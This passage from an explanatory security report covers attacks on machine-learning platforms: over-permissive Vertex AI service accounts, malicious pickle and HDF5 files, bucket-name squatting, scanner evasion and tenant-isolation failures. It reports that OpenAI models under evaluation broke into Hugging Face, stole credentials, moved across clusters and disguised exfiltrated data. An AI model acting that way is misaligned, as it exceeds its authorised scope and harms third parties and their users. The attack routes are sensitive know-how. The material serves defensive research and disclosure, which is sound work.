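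Unit 42 argues that a thief with the adapter could replicate a company's fine-tuning. That is true if the thief also has the base model, which anyone can get in Llama's case. An adapter for a model that only Google holds would be much harder to use, although the adapter's weights might still reveal something about the training data.

Unit 42 reported no theft from a real customer by either route. Google deployed fixes that Unit 42 says "eliminate these specific issues".

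### Whether the repairs removed the cause

In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reported another problem involving the Custom Code Service Agent. Vertex AI attached this account to the head machine of each Ray cluster that Google runs for customers. Google's console also let people with only the Viewer role, which is meant for looking at resources without changing them, open a command window with full administrator rights on that machine. They could then take the account's token and use it to read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data.

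The account had a very large set of permissions (*S* in the formula above), but the token's smaller scope (*T*) blocked some of them, such as obtaining credentials for other service accounts.

Shparaga and Hasson, of the security company XM Cyber, found a similar problem in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which software tools to use. Someone with permission to update an agent could put their own code into one of its tools and run it under the agent's default account. That account could read users' chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the project's storage buckets. Google replied that both services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team.

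Two months later, Unit 42 published research on the same default account. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) records the disclosure under 31 March. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how the researchers deployed an agent built to return its own credentials. They used those credentials to read every storage bucket in the customer's project and to download restricted container images containing Google's proprietary code. Like ModeLeak, this was a demonstration in a controlled environment.

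Here the token's scope was too wide. It covered Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, and customers could not edit it. The account had no permission to use those services by default, so the researchers did not access anyone's mail. But a customer who later granted such a permission could not have narrowed the token's scope to limit the account's access.

After the report, Google changed how its development kit deploys agents and revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own. Google also told Unit 42 that the default account could not alter the images Google uses in production. Altering those images might have allowed an attack to spread from one customer to others.

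These repairs appear to have blocked particular attack routes without removing the cause, which is a default account that can read most of a project and whose credentials are available to any code the customer runs. Fourteen months after ModeLeak, researchers could still get broad access to storage through the same account that Unit 42 had used. Google Cloud still runs custom training containers under that account unless the customer specifies another.

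A broad default is defensible because the bucket a customer will train from isn't known in advance, and a new customer's first job would fail if its account could open none of them. That justifies broad access for an engineer who can already access the data, but not an administrator's command window for someone with a read-only role.

Microsoft has made a similar choice in Azure Machine Learning (Azure ML). The service stores the scripts that run each pipeline in a linked storage account and runs them on a machine with its own identity. Orca Security found that anyone able to edit those scripts could run code with that identity's permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* reports that, with default settings, this could lead to control of the customer's whole subscription, the unit Azure uses to group and bill services. Orca adds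 that the severity depends on the identity assigned to the machine. Microsoft told Orca that the behaviour was intended.

NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a similar attack, which reached notebooks through excess permissions on storage. It also describes a flaw, since fixed, that let someone with the Reader role run code in notebooks. Azure ML customers should therefore treat write access to the linked storage as permission to run code.

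### What valid credentials were enough to do

IBM's X-Force Red, a team that attacks clients' systems with their consent, studied how much an intruder could do on these platforms with a stolen login, without exploiting any flaw. In January 2025 it published *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, in which Hawkins and Thompson copied models from Azure ML and Vertex AI and private datasets from BigML, a smaller commercial platform. Hawkins's later study, *Becoming the trainer*, extended the work to SageMaker and to MLflow, an open-source program for tracking training runs and storing models. The team had used the scenarios in that study in tests for clients.

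| Platform | What the intruder had | What it was enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Azure ML | A data scientist's access token, obtained by phishing | Copying models and replacing them |
| BigML | An API key left in public code | Copying private datasets |
| Vertex AI | Access tokens from an engineer's workstation | Copying the models that the engineer could open |
| MLflow | A password left in a notebook | Copying models from the registry |
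| SageMaker | Read-only access to SageMaker and storage | Copying models |
| SageMaker | Read-only access to SageMaker, write access to storage | Replacing a model with an altered one |
| SageMaker | Full access to SageMaker | Running code on a notebook machine as its administrator |

Read-only access in SageMaker was enough to steal a model, yet organisations often grant such access freely because it seems harmless. Hawkins calls the permissions in these scenarios the minimum, but they come from Amazon's ready-made policies, which cover every bucket in the account. An attacker who wanted only one model could steal it with even fewer permissions.

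In the test, the intruder replaced a SageMaker model without needing permission to change the model registry. The registry entry points to files in a storage bucket, and the intruder overwrote those files without changing the entry. The new file ran the intruder's code when the endpoint loaded it, which some model formats allow. A hospital that limits who may publish to the registry also has to limit who may write to the bucket, or check the files against a known fingerprint before loading them.

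In several scenarios, the intruder went through more than one system. In one, the intruder used a data scientist's login to open a notebook in Azure ML, found the MLflow password written in it and copied models from MLflow. In another, the intruder used a stolen token for the company's code repository to alter a training script, which SageMaker later fetched and ran. The intruder then obtained the credentials stored in the training machine's settings. Fireworks' evaluation jobs exposed credentials in a similar way in a real breach.

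Hawkins also published searches for detecting these attacks in a cloud's logs. The search for SageMaker theft looks for one identity at one network address that lists the models, reads their descriptions and downloads files within 24 hours. A data scientist comparing models may do the same, so a defender needs another sign, such as an unfamiliar address. The search also requires logs of individual file downloads, which AWS does not record unless the customer turns them on.

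*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, describes an exercise in which Microsoft's AI red team set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. The team entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and the training data, and copied both. It used the copies offline to design inputs that the model would misjudge, then disrupted the live service by sending it those inputs through an exposed interface.

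Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes what appears to be the same exercise. The service assigned containers and virtual machines to physical hardware. Anyone could read the training data and key parts of the system that collected it, and the team used these to build a rough model of its own. According to MITRE's record, the team took the actual model file, but in Dark Reading's version the rough copy was enough to plan the attack. The team could interfere with the live model without permission to change its weights because it had used the training data to work out which inputs to send.

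### How common the unsafe defaults are

The most widely quoted figures come from Tenable (2025), which sells cloud security software. It reported in March 2025 that 77% of organisations using notebooks in Vertex AI had at least one notebook with the default Compute Engine service account attached. Google long gave this account the Editor role, which can change most things in a project, although organisations created since May 2024 no longer get that grant automatically. Tenable also reported that 91% of organisations using SageMaker had at least one notebook that gave its user root access, meaning full control of the notebook's machine.

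Tenable also looked at Bedrock, Amazon's service for using and customising language models. Among organisations using Bedrock, 14% had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of training data, and 5% had at least one bucket with overly broad permissions. A bucket without an explicit block may still be closed to the public by its other rules.

Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* explains that the figures draw on two years of data from systems in production, and that the research also feeds into the company's product. Tenable has an interest in alarming numbers, and counting organisations with "at least one" bad setting produces high ones. If every organisation had ten notebooks, and each notebook independently had a 14% chance of keeping the default account, the share with at least one would be

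1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%

The 77% figure could be true even if most notebooks were set up properly. Root access also matters less than it sounds, because it gives an intruder control of the notebook's machine, but the execution role determines which buckets the intruder can open.

Tenable's later *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) finds that 18% of organisations have roles that Amazon's AI services can assume and that carry seriously excessive permissions. This share is much smaller than the earlier figure, but it is more relevant to an intruder because these roles could give someone who compromises one job access to a whole account. Tenable also found that 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive. Deleting an unused role is about the easiest improvement a customer can make.

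### One narrow identity per job

According to the formula, the remedy is to make *S* small. This is the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. The hospital would replace its shared account with a separate one for each kind of job.

| Job | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting notes | The records system | The notes bucket |
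| Training | The notes, the labels and the base weights | One folder for this job's checkpoints and adapter |
| Evaluation | The adapter, the base weights and a held-back set of notes | A results folder |
| Serving | The adapter and the base weights | The log of its own requests |

An intruder who took over the serving container could copy the adapter but not the training notes. An intruder who altered the training job could read the notes but not change the labels or replace the deployed model.

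Vertex AI supports this arrangement by letting a customer name a custom service account for a single job or deployed model, which overrides the default account. For some kinds of cluster, Google Cloud also requires users to have permission to act as the custom account, which restores the missing check. The hospital should give that permission only to people who are allowed to see the data.

Accounts with narrow permissions work best in separate projects. The altered model in ModeLeak could copy the other models deployed from its project, so a model downloaded from a public site should first run in a project that contains nothing valuable. Unit 42 recommends keeping test and production environments separate and letting very few people deploy models where sensitive models are running.

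All this takes time. With four kinds of job, three models and separate test and production environments, the hospital would need 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 accounts instead of one, and someone has to work out which permissions each job needs. If they leave one out, the job fails, possibly hours into training when it first tries to save a checkpoint. An engineer under pressure will be tempted to fix the failure by granting access to everything.

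Ready-made roles save some of that work, but Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that they often contain more permissions than a customer needs. It suggests custom roles, which the customer must update as its jobs change. Templates reduce this work because an engineer can write the permissions for a training job once and have the system create an account for each new model. The template should also delete the account when the model is retired, or the hospital will accumulate inactive roles like those Tenable counted.

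Notebooks are the hardest part of the pipeline to restrict, because a data scientist exploring the notes cannot list in advance every file that might be useful. A reasonable compromise is to let the notebook read a de-identified sample and let only the scheduled training job, which runs code a colleague has reviewed, read the full notes. This is less convenient for the data scientist, who also has to wait for the review.

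Even a training account with only the permissions it needs must be able to read the training data. An intruder who gets code past the reviewer can therefore still take all 487 notes, unless network settings prevent the training machine from sending them anywhere.

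## Model and dataset files that run code when opened

Some model files contain code that runs as soon as a program opens them, with all of that program's permissions. A colleague reviewing the hospital's training script would not see this code. This is how the altered file in Hawkins's SageMaker test could run the intruder's code on the endpoint that loaded it. Dataset files can do similar damage if the software that reads them acts on their contents.

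### How a pickle file runs a program

While a model is in use, its weights and settings are objects in a computer's memory. To save them, a program uses serialization, which converts the objects into a sequence of bytes and writes the bytes to a file. In deserialization, a program reads the file and rebuilds the objects.

Python, the main programming language of machine learning, comes with a serialization module called pickle, which can save objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of short instructions for rebuilding those objects. Most of the instructions supply a number, a piece of text or a list. Others name a Python function, supply its inputs and have the loader call it, because complicated objects may need a function to put their parts back together. But whoever wrote the file chose the function, and pickle's standard loader will call almost any function that Python can find on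 the machine, including functions that start other programs, read files or send data over a network.

As Hadad points out in *Pickle in the Middle* (2026), the call happens during loading, before the program can check what kind of object it has received. A program that opens the file and then rejects it as invalid has already made the call. Pickle's developers meant it to work this way, so no patch is coming. Python's documentation warns users to open only pickles they trust.

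Several common model formats use pickle. Joblib, which many people use to save the smaller statistical models built with the scikit-learn library, relies on it, and PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, has long saved its models with it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default loads only weights and a short list of simple objects from these files. Users can turn this restriction off, and in versions up to 2.5.1 a flaw let a specially made file run code even when users had turned the restriction on.

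### A format that holds only numbers

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle for neural networks. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives each weight matrix's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest is the weights themselves. In the hospital's adapter, a matrix *A* with 16 rows and 8192 columns takes up

16 × 8192 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

at 2 bytes per weight. The loader checks that the header sets aside that many bytes, then copies them into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function. A programming error in the loader could still be dangerous, but when the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code in 2023, it found no way for a file to run a program.

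Safetensors does not stop an attacker from copying or changing the weights. Altered weights load normally, so the format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

The safetensors format also covers only the weights. Many models on public sites come with Python files that define an unusual architecture, and a user who lets the loader run those files runs the publisher's code, however the weights are stored. The hospital's own checkpoints may also mix formats. Common training tools save the weights as safetensors but save the optimizer's state, the running averages that a job needs to resume, in PyTorch's older format. An intruder who can write to the checkpoint folder could replace the optimizer file with one that runs malicious code when the job restarts.

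Safetensors cannot replace joblib for most scikit-learn models. It stores only arrays of numbers, whereas a decision tree, for example, is a structure of branches and rules. People still usually share these models as pickle files, and Hadad used one to attack Vertex AI.

### Pickle in the Middle

The flaw was in the Python library that developers install to use Vertex AI. When a developer uploads a model from a laptop or notebook, the library first copies the files to a staging bucket. The model registry points to the files in that bucket, and Google's service agent reads them and loads them into the serving container.

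If the developer had not named a staging bucket, the library built a name from the project's ID and region. Project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so the attacker could claim the name by creating the bucket first in their own project. The library checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it, so it uploaded the victim's model to the attacker's bucket.

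At that point the attacker already had a copy of the model, and would have had one even if the developer had used safetensors. Running code in the victim's serving system was harder, because the attacker had to replace the file before the service agent read it. Hadad, of Unit 42, measured a gap of about 2.5 seconds. That is too short to swap the file by hand, but in the test a program that reacted to the upload had finished the swap after 1.4 seconds. The developer saw nothing unusual and deployed the model, and the serving container opened the substituted joblib file and ran the code in it.

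The code took the token of the container's service account. The token had the broadest scope that Google Cloud offers, so only the account's permissions limited its use. Those permissions were enough to read the files of other models deployed through the same Google-managed project, including one complete model with its trained weights. They were also enough to list the names of the victim's BigQuery tables and the accounts with access to them, and to read logs describing Google's own serving clusters. Hadad demonstrated all this in a test environment.

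The attack worked only if the developer relied on the default bucket name and the project had never used that default bucket in that region. Customers who had already uploaded models this way owned the name, so new projects and old ones expanding into a new region were the most exposed.

Unit 42 found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library, the latest when it tested them, and reported it to Google on 5 March 2026. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name to make it unpredictable. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing check of bucket ownership. Hadad recommends version 1.148.0 or later and advises developers to specify their own staging bucket. Versions 1.141 to 1.143 came out before either fix, so it is safest to treat them as affected too.

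The Hacker News reported that Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use the technique. It also noted that the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier used in public vulnerability catalogues. Many security tools use these numbers to find outdated software, so they would miss this flaw. Google cannot install the new version for its customers because the library runs on their laptops, notebooks and build servers. A hospital that updated its production systems but forgot one data scientist's notebook would still have been open to the attack through that notebook.

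This was the second flaw of its kind in Vertex AI within a few months. In February, according to The Hacker News, Google fixed a predictable bucket name in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for comparing training runs, that had also let outsiders steal models and run code. More such flaws may emerge soon because they have become easier to find. Hadad used a language model to search the library for cloud resources whose names depended on a customer's details, and found that it greatly shortened work that used to take days.

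### A malicious dataset at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face began with a dataset. Programs on Hugging Face's servers, called processing workers, automatically open datasets uploaded by strangers so that visitors can preview and search them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the intruders were its own models, which it was evaluating for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that a malicious dataset had run code on a worker in two ways. Its technical report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), corrected that account. Only one of the two methods ran code, according to the report's summary, as reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The other made the worker read files on its own machine and expose their contents.

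The files that did this were in HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can keep part of its data in a separate file and record where that file is. The intruder uploaded valid HDF5 files that pointed to files on Hugging Face's own server. The worker read those files and returned their contents through the site's public interface, as if they were part of the dataset. This gave the intruder the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained secrets and access tokens. In *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, Heber (2026) stresses that the format behaved as documented and ran none of the intruder's code. Heber directs the organisation that maintains HDF5, and so has a reason to defend it, but accepts that "working as designed" does not settle the matter. Even a format that doesn't run code when loaded, as pickle can, may expose a server's secrets if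 the program reading it has access to them.

The other method used the dataset's configuration file, which holds its settings. Hugging Face's software treated part of this file as a template, which is text with gaps that a program fills in by evaluating short expressions. The intruder wrote an expression that ran as a program on the worker. Security engineers call this template injection. It works because the software evaluates text from a stranger instead of treating it as plain text.

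#### From one worker to several clusters

The intruder used the worker to take control of its host machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) attributes the largest gain in access to one stolen credential. Several clusters shared it, and a configuration mistake had given it administrator rights over all of them. The intruder also found a key for signing identity tokens and could then create valid tokens instead of stealing them. Researchers have demonstrated the same kind of excess permissions on managed platforms, but these were on a company's own clusters.

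Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the intruder took between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed, but an intruder that can try thousands of routes in a few days needs only a few to work. It was inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half of those days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach), which lists the damage in more detail than the summary does. The table combines the findings in Hugging Face's two accounts with details that Dubach and noze took from the technical report.

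| Asset | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|
| Customers' datasets | The intruder accessed five |
| Records of searches on the dataset server | The intruder read them |
| Internal database behind the dataset server | The intruder read it; no sign of changes or copying in bulk |
| Credentials | The intruder obtained cloud, cluster and service credentials, including one stored secret that held 136 keys; access controls blocked 84 other attempts on key stores |
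| Source code | The intruder reached a small number of repositories and could write to them; no unauthorised changes |
| Public models, datasets and hosted apps | No evidence of tampering |
| Published packages and container images | They matched their expected fingerprints |

The names and contents of the five datasets suggested a link to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. Hugging Face at first said the datasets contained the tests' solutions. On 30 July it revised this to say only that the datasets appeared to be connected to the tests, so it is not certain that they held any solutions.

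The last two rows of the table rest on different kinds of evidence. A fingerprint comparison can show that a package is unchanged, but a finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how complete the logs are and how well investigators can read them. The intruder had disguised the data it sent out through Hugging Face's own interface and through datasets it created on the site. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. After a breach like this, a company that replaces only the keys visible in its logs will leave some stolen ones working. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about, started on a wider set as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

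The company also closed both routes through the dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Containers there can no longer get credentials from the metadata service. Several security tools had raised alerts during the intrusion, but nothing had combined them into one urgent warning. The company says that serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

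#### Modal and its customer

The intruder ran part of the operation from a machine at Modal, a New York company that rents out cloud computing for AI work. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that a customer had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The intruder's code stayed inside that customer's container, and Modal found no effect on other customers. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, repeated this on the record to Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. Early reports had counted Modal as a second victim.

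Modal has an interest in giving this account, but Hugging Face amended its own report to agree that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". The customer made the same mistake as the operators who put Ray clusters on the internet. Modal requires a login by default, so the customer must have chosen to allow visitors without one. The mistake mainly harmed another company, which had no contract with the customer and could not have known that the open application existed.

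### Scanners and what they miss

Hugging Face runs several malware scanners on the files users upload. A scanner for pickle files typically reads the instructions without running them and checks the functions they name against a denylist of functions that a model should not need. This catches careless attackers, but a determined one can search Python's many functions for one that does the same harm and is not on the list.

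*PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates the weakness with test files. One used a standard Python library to write to a file of the attacker's choosing. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, passed it because the library was missing from its denylist. ModelTracer, which opens a file and monitors what happens, also passed it because it does not count writing to a file as malicious. Another test file reached a harmful function through a module that ModelScan allowed. ModelTracer detected this one, but only after the function had run. A scanner that opens files therefore needs as much protection as any other program that opens them.

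Scanners can also misidentify a file's type. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanners built into Hugging Face with malicious files for Keras, a library for neural networks, and skops, a format intended as a safer way to share scikit-learn models. Picklescan detected none of them. It labelled them all "not a pickle", including one that contained a malicious pickle, apparently because of the file's extension. The scanner from the security company Protect AI flagged an ordinary malicious pickle but not two malicious skops files. Hugging Face shows users the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so a malicious file looks clean only if all of them miss it.

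*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents ModelShield, a detector that identifies malicious models by what they do when they run. At least ten of the malicious models it found on Hugging Face had passed the site's own scanner. Most of those ten had been online for a day or less and had no downloads, and their names suggest that people had uploaded them to test scanners. One had been online for 13 days and had 192 downloads. These ten include only models that ModelShield caught, so they don't show what share of all malicious models the site's scanner misses.

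Researchers keep finding new ways to evade scanners. *ShadowPickle* (2026) presents three more, along with a tool that generates test files so that scanner makers can evaluate their products. It also gives some idea of how rare malicious models are. An earlier project, MalHug, found 91 among about 760,000 models from Hugging Face, or roughly one in 8,400. ModelTracer's developers found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. Each count includes only the models that a particular detector flagged, so the real numbers may be higher.

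This rarity makes stricter scanning difficult. Suppose a scanner caught all 91 of MalHug's malicious models but also raised a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag

0.01 × 759,909 ≈ 7,600

harmless models, about 84 for every malicious one, and users would soon learn to ignore it. Scanner makers therefore have a reason to flag only what is clearly suspicious, which leaves room for anything less obvious. A scan is still worth running because it costs little and removes known attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe.

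### Loading files in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running unvetted code. If a loader runs in a sandbox with no keys, no network connection and access to only one file, malicious code in that file has nothing to steal and no way to send data out. This works even if nobody recognises the attack. It would have greatly reduced the harm at Hugging Face, where the worker had secrets in its environment variables and a route to other systems.

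Heber recommends that services run HDF5 readers with as little access to the file system as possible and refuse references to outside files unless they need them. Services should be equally cautious with other features that let an HDF5 file draw on outside files or load extra software. Modal advises customers who run strangers' code to limit that code's outgoing network access. Neither measure takes much effort, but preview services like Hugging Face's tend to develop from tools built for trusted files and keep those tools' permissions.

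Isolation is harder for a model in use. The hospital's serving container has to hold the weights and receive patients' details, so it always contains something worth taking. One solution is to open a suspect pickle once, in an empty sandbox, write its weights to a safetensors file and pass on only that file. Each conversion needs a new sandbox. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over a public service that converted models for Hugging Face users, and then propose changes to other people's models under the service's identity. Even in a new sandbox, malicious code can alter the weights before writing them to the new file, so conversion removes the code but does not make the weights trustworthy.

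A restricted loader can also limit the damage. *PickleBall* analyzes a machine learning library's source code to find which functions its models need, then lets a pickle call only those. In tests it refused every malicious model and loaded about four-fifths of the harmless ones. This is safer than a denylist because it blocks even functions that nobody thought to list. But engineers whose harmless models won't load are likely to go back to the ordinary loader.

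### What a signature proves

Model signing lets a user check that a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash *h*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key:

*h* = H(file), *s* = Sign(*k*_private, *h*)

The user computes the hash of the received file and checks it against the signature *s* with the publisher's public key. Unlike Azure's shareable links, this method uses different keys for signing and checking, so an intruder who takes over the machine that checks signatures cannot forge one. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

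Signing would have stopped the swap in Pickle in the Middle if the serving container had checked the signature before opening the file. A check on the developer's laptop would have missed the swap, which came after the upload. Signing would also have stopped the intruder in Hawkins's test. The hospital could have its training job send each adapter to a separate signing service and its endpoint refuse any adapter without a valid signature. The signing key must stay out of reach of anyone who can write to the bucket, or an intruder could replace the file and sign the replacement.

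A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. A publisher may sign a model without knowing that someone altered its training data, and an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own name. The uploader of the dataset used to break into Hugging Face could also have given it a valid signature.

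## How one customer can reach another on shared machines

A model platform's business is running customers' models and training scripts, so it cannot refuse code from strangers. It has to assume that some of this code is hostile, regardless of who signed it, and isolate it from other customers' work.

Giving every customer separate hardware would do much of that, but would leave a lot of it idle. Stored at 4 bits per weight, the hospital's model needs only one GPU, and a server for AI work usually has eight, so renting a whole server for that model would leave seven unused. Providers therefore let several tenants share equipment. Some also run models on spare machines and charge by the token, a trend that SiliconANGLE's *Multi-tenancy expands secure enterprise AI infrastructure* (2026) links to idle GPU capacity.

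Several layers, most of them software, keep the tenants apart.

| Layer | What it separates | What one failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Programs on one server that share an operating system kernel | Other tenants' weights, data and prompts on that server |
| Virtual machine | Whole operating systems on one server | The same, for every virtual machine on the server |
| Cluster control software | Tenants' jobs, keys and permissions across many servers | Every tenant's jobs and stored keys |
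| Storage network | One tenant's file shares from another's | Training data, code and checkpoints |
| Fast network between GPUs | Groups of servers that exchange data during training | Names of other tenants' machines, and sometimes control of network settings |
| Monitoring | Each tenant's logs and measurements | What other tenants are running, and whatever their logs contain |

On a server with eight GPUs and one tenant on each, an intruder who escapes from a container can reach seven other tenants. Control software may manage hundreds of servers, so a failure there affects far more tenants. Even when every layer of isolation works, tenants that share a chip may still leak information through timing or data left in memory.

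### Three model platforms in 2024

In 2024 Wiz published a series of tests of AI platforms. Its researchers signed up as ordinary customers and tried to reach other customers' work. Nobody reported a theft through any of the routes they found.

Researchers from Wiz uploaded a private model to Hugging Face in a pickle file and asked the site's inference service to run it. Hugging Face ran even the pickle files that its scanners had labelled dangerous, because so many people still used the format. The researchers' code ran in a container managed by Kubernetes, the most common program for running containers across many servers. From inside the container they could query the metadata service and get the server's identity, which let them list the containers in the cluster and read secrets. In a short incident record, Wiz describes the result as access to other customers' models, apps and datasets,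 but in its full account it says only that the secrets could have led to such access.

The researchers found another weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. Its build machines stored the finished container images in a registry shared by multiple customers, and any build could overwrite any image there. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered one.

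Wiz recommended blocking containers from the metadata service and requiring a login for internal registries. Hugging Face announced that it had resolved all the issues and had tightened the separation between the areas where models run. It kept accepting pickle files as a compromise. It closed the metadata service to containers in its dataset clusters only after the July 2026 breach, so it had apparently not applied what it learned from one service to the others.

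Replicate, another company that runs models for its users, had a different weakness. Each customer's model ran in a container next to a trusted program, which collected requests from a central queue and sent back the answers. The model and the trusted program ran as separate processes but shared a network connection. The researchers had no password for the queue but did not need one, because the trusted program was already logged in, its traffic was unencrypted, and the model's container had enough network privileges to add instructions to that traffic.

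The researchers tested this on a request from a second account of their own. They read the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. The queue handled requests from many customers, so Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* concludes that an attacker could have reached all of those customers' prompts and results.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (posted by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke), Replicate explained that it had known the traffic needed encryption. It had put the work off because it believed the containers' network isolation gave it more time, but it had missed that the model and the trusted program shared a network. On 2 February 2024, less than 24 hours after Wiz advised it, Replicate removed the extra network privileges from model containers. By 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from those containers. It found no evidence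 that anyone but Wiz had known of the flaw.

The researchers got furthest at SAP, the German business-software company, whose AI Core platform trains and runs models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how they started an ordinary training job. SAP refused to run containers as administrator, and a filter beside each job blocked nearly all its network traffic. However, a customer could choose the user number under which a job ran, including the filter's own number, and the filter exempted its own traffic. A job with that number could reach SAP's internal network, where several services required no password:

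- Six file shares held customers' code and training data, in folders labelled by customer.
- A log server revealed AWS keys that opened a bucket of logs, including logs from customers' jobs.
- A program for installing software gave out the passwords for SAP's container images and let the researchers make themselves administrators of the whole cluster.

With administrator access, the researchers could also read the keys that customers had stored to let their jobs fetch data from other clouds. They retrieved their own account's keys for AWS, SAP's database service and a container registry. An intruder who got past SAP's separation between customers could therefore have entered those customers' accounts at other companies.

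Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP released its first fix on 16 February. Twelve days later, the researchers bypassed that fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz says that no customer data was compromised. SAP's filter was a reasonable defence, but almost nothing behind it checked a user's identity. Passwords on the file shares and the installer would have stopped an attacker who bypassed the filter from taking control of the cluster.

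### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

At Replicate and SAP, the researchers bypassed their container's isolation through a network. In other cases, they escaped the container itself by exploiting flaws in software that almost every GPU provider runs.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the server's GPUs, which they cannot normally use. One of its helper programs runs on the server with full administrator rights while a container is being set up. In versions with the flaw CVE-2025-23266, this helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, including variables that make a program load extra code when it starts. Whoever built the image could therefore make the helper, another confused deputy, run their code outside the container with administrator rights. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege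 Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) traces the flaw to the lack of restrictions on these variables.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that the attack needed only a very short image definition. Wiz submitted the flaw on 17 May 2025 at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and NVIDIA published it on 15 July with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7, although one operating mode was vulnerable only in versions before 1.17.5. Version 1.17.8 prevents the dangerous variables from reaching the helper. Operators who cannot upgrade at once can switch the helper off. An assessment from 18 July 2025 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the flaw's public catalogue entry, lists no known exploitation.

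Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical", mainly because of the access an attacker needs beforehand. That makes sense for a company that runs only its own containers, but on a platform that sells the right to run containers, every customer already has that access.

An earlier flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, let a specially built image gain access to the server's whole file system. The toolkit checked all the file locations before attaching them to the container one by one, but attaching one could change where the next one pointed. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, used this flaw at two companies. On a Replicate server they found the password for the central queue that Wiz had reached before, and used it to reach the queue again. Encrypting traffic did not block this route. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace service they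 found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, with access to models, source code and customers' secrets. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

Wiz advises providers never to rely on containers alone and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who breaks out of a container inside it is still confined to the virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach other customers.

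### SemiAnalysis's audit of GPU clouds

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested the separation between tenants at many more companies. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 30 August 2026) reports extensive tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers, mostly between April and July. The testers looked only for wrong settings and publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years.

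Several providers were still vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266 a year after it was fixed. The testers escaped from their containers, gained administrator access to the virtual machines underneath, and stopped there. A summary in the article also mentions escapes from virtual machines, but the article describes only container escapes in detail.

#### Names and measurements

Many GPU clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand, a fast network that carries gradients and other training data. It separates tenants with partition keys, numbers that determine which devices can communicate. One provider had given the testers' cluster a new partition but left the default one active, so the testers could list 532 hostnames and other endpoints. The names revealed other customers and some of the provider's internal systems. The testers stopped there and told the provider to remove the default key.

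At another provider, the testers could see 80 machines on the network but could not get their own four machines to communicate over it. The provider said it had handed over the cluster in a hurry, before finishing the setup. A single key belonging to the provider also gave administrator access to every machine in that cluster.

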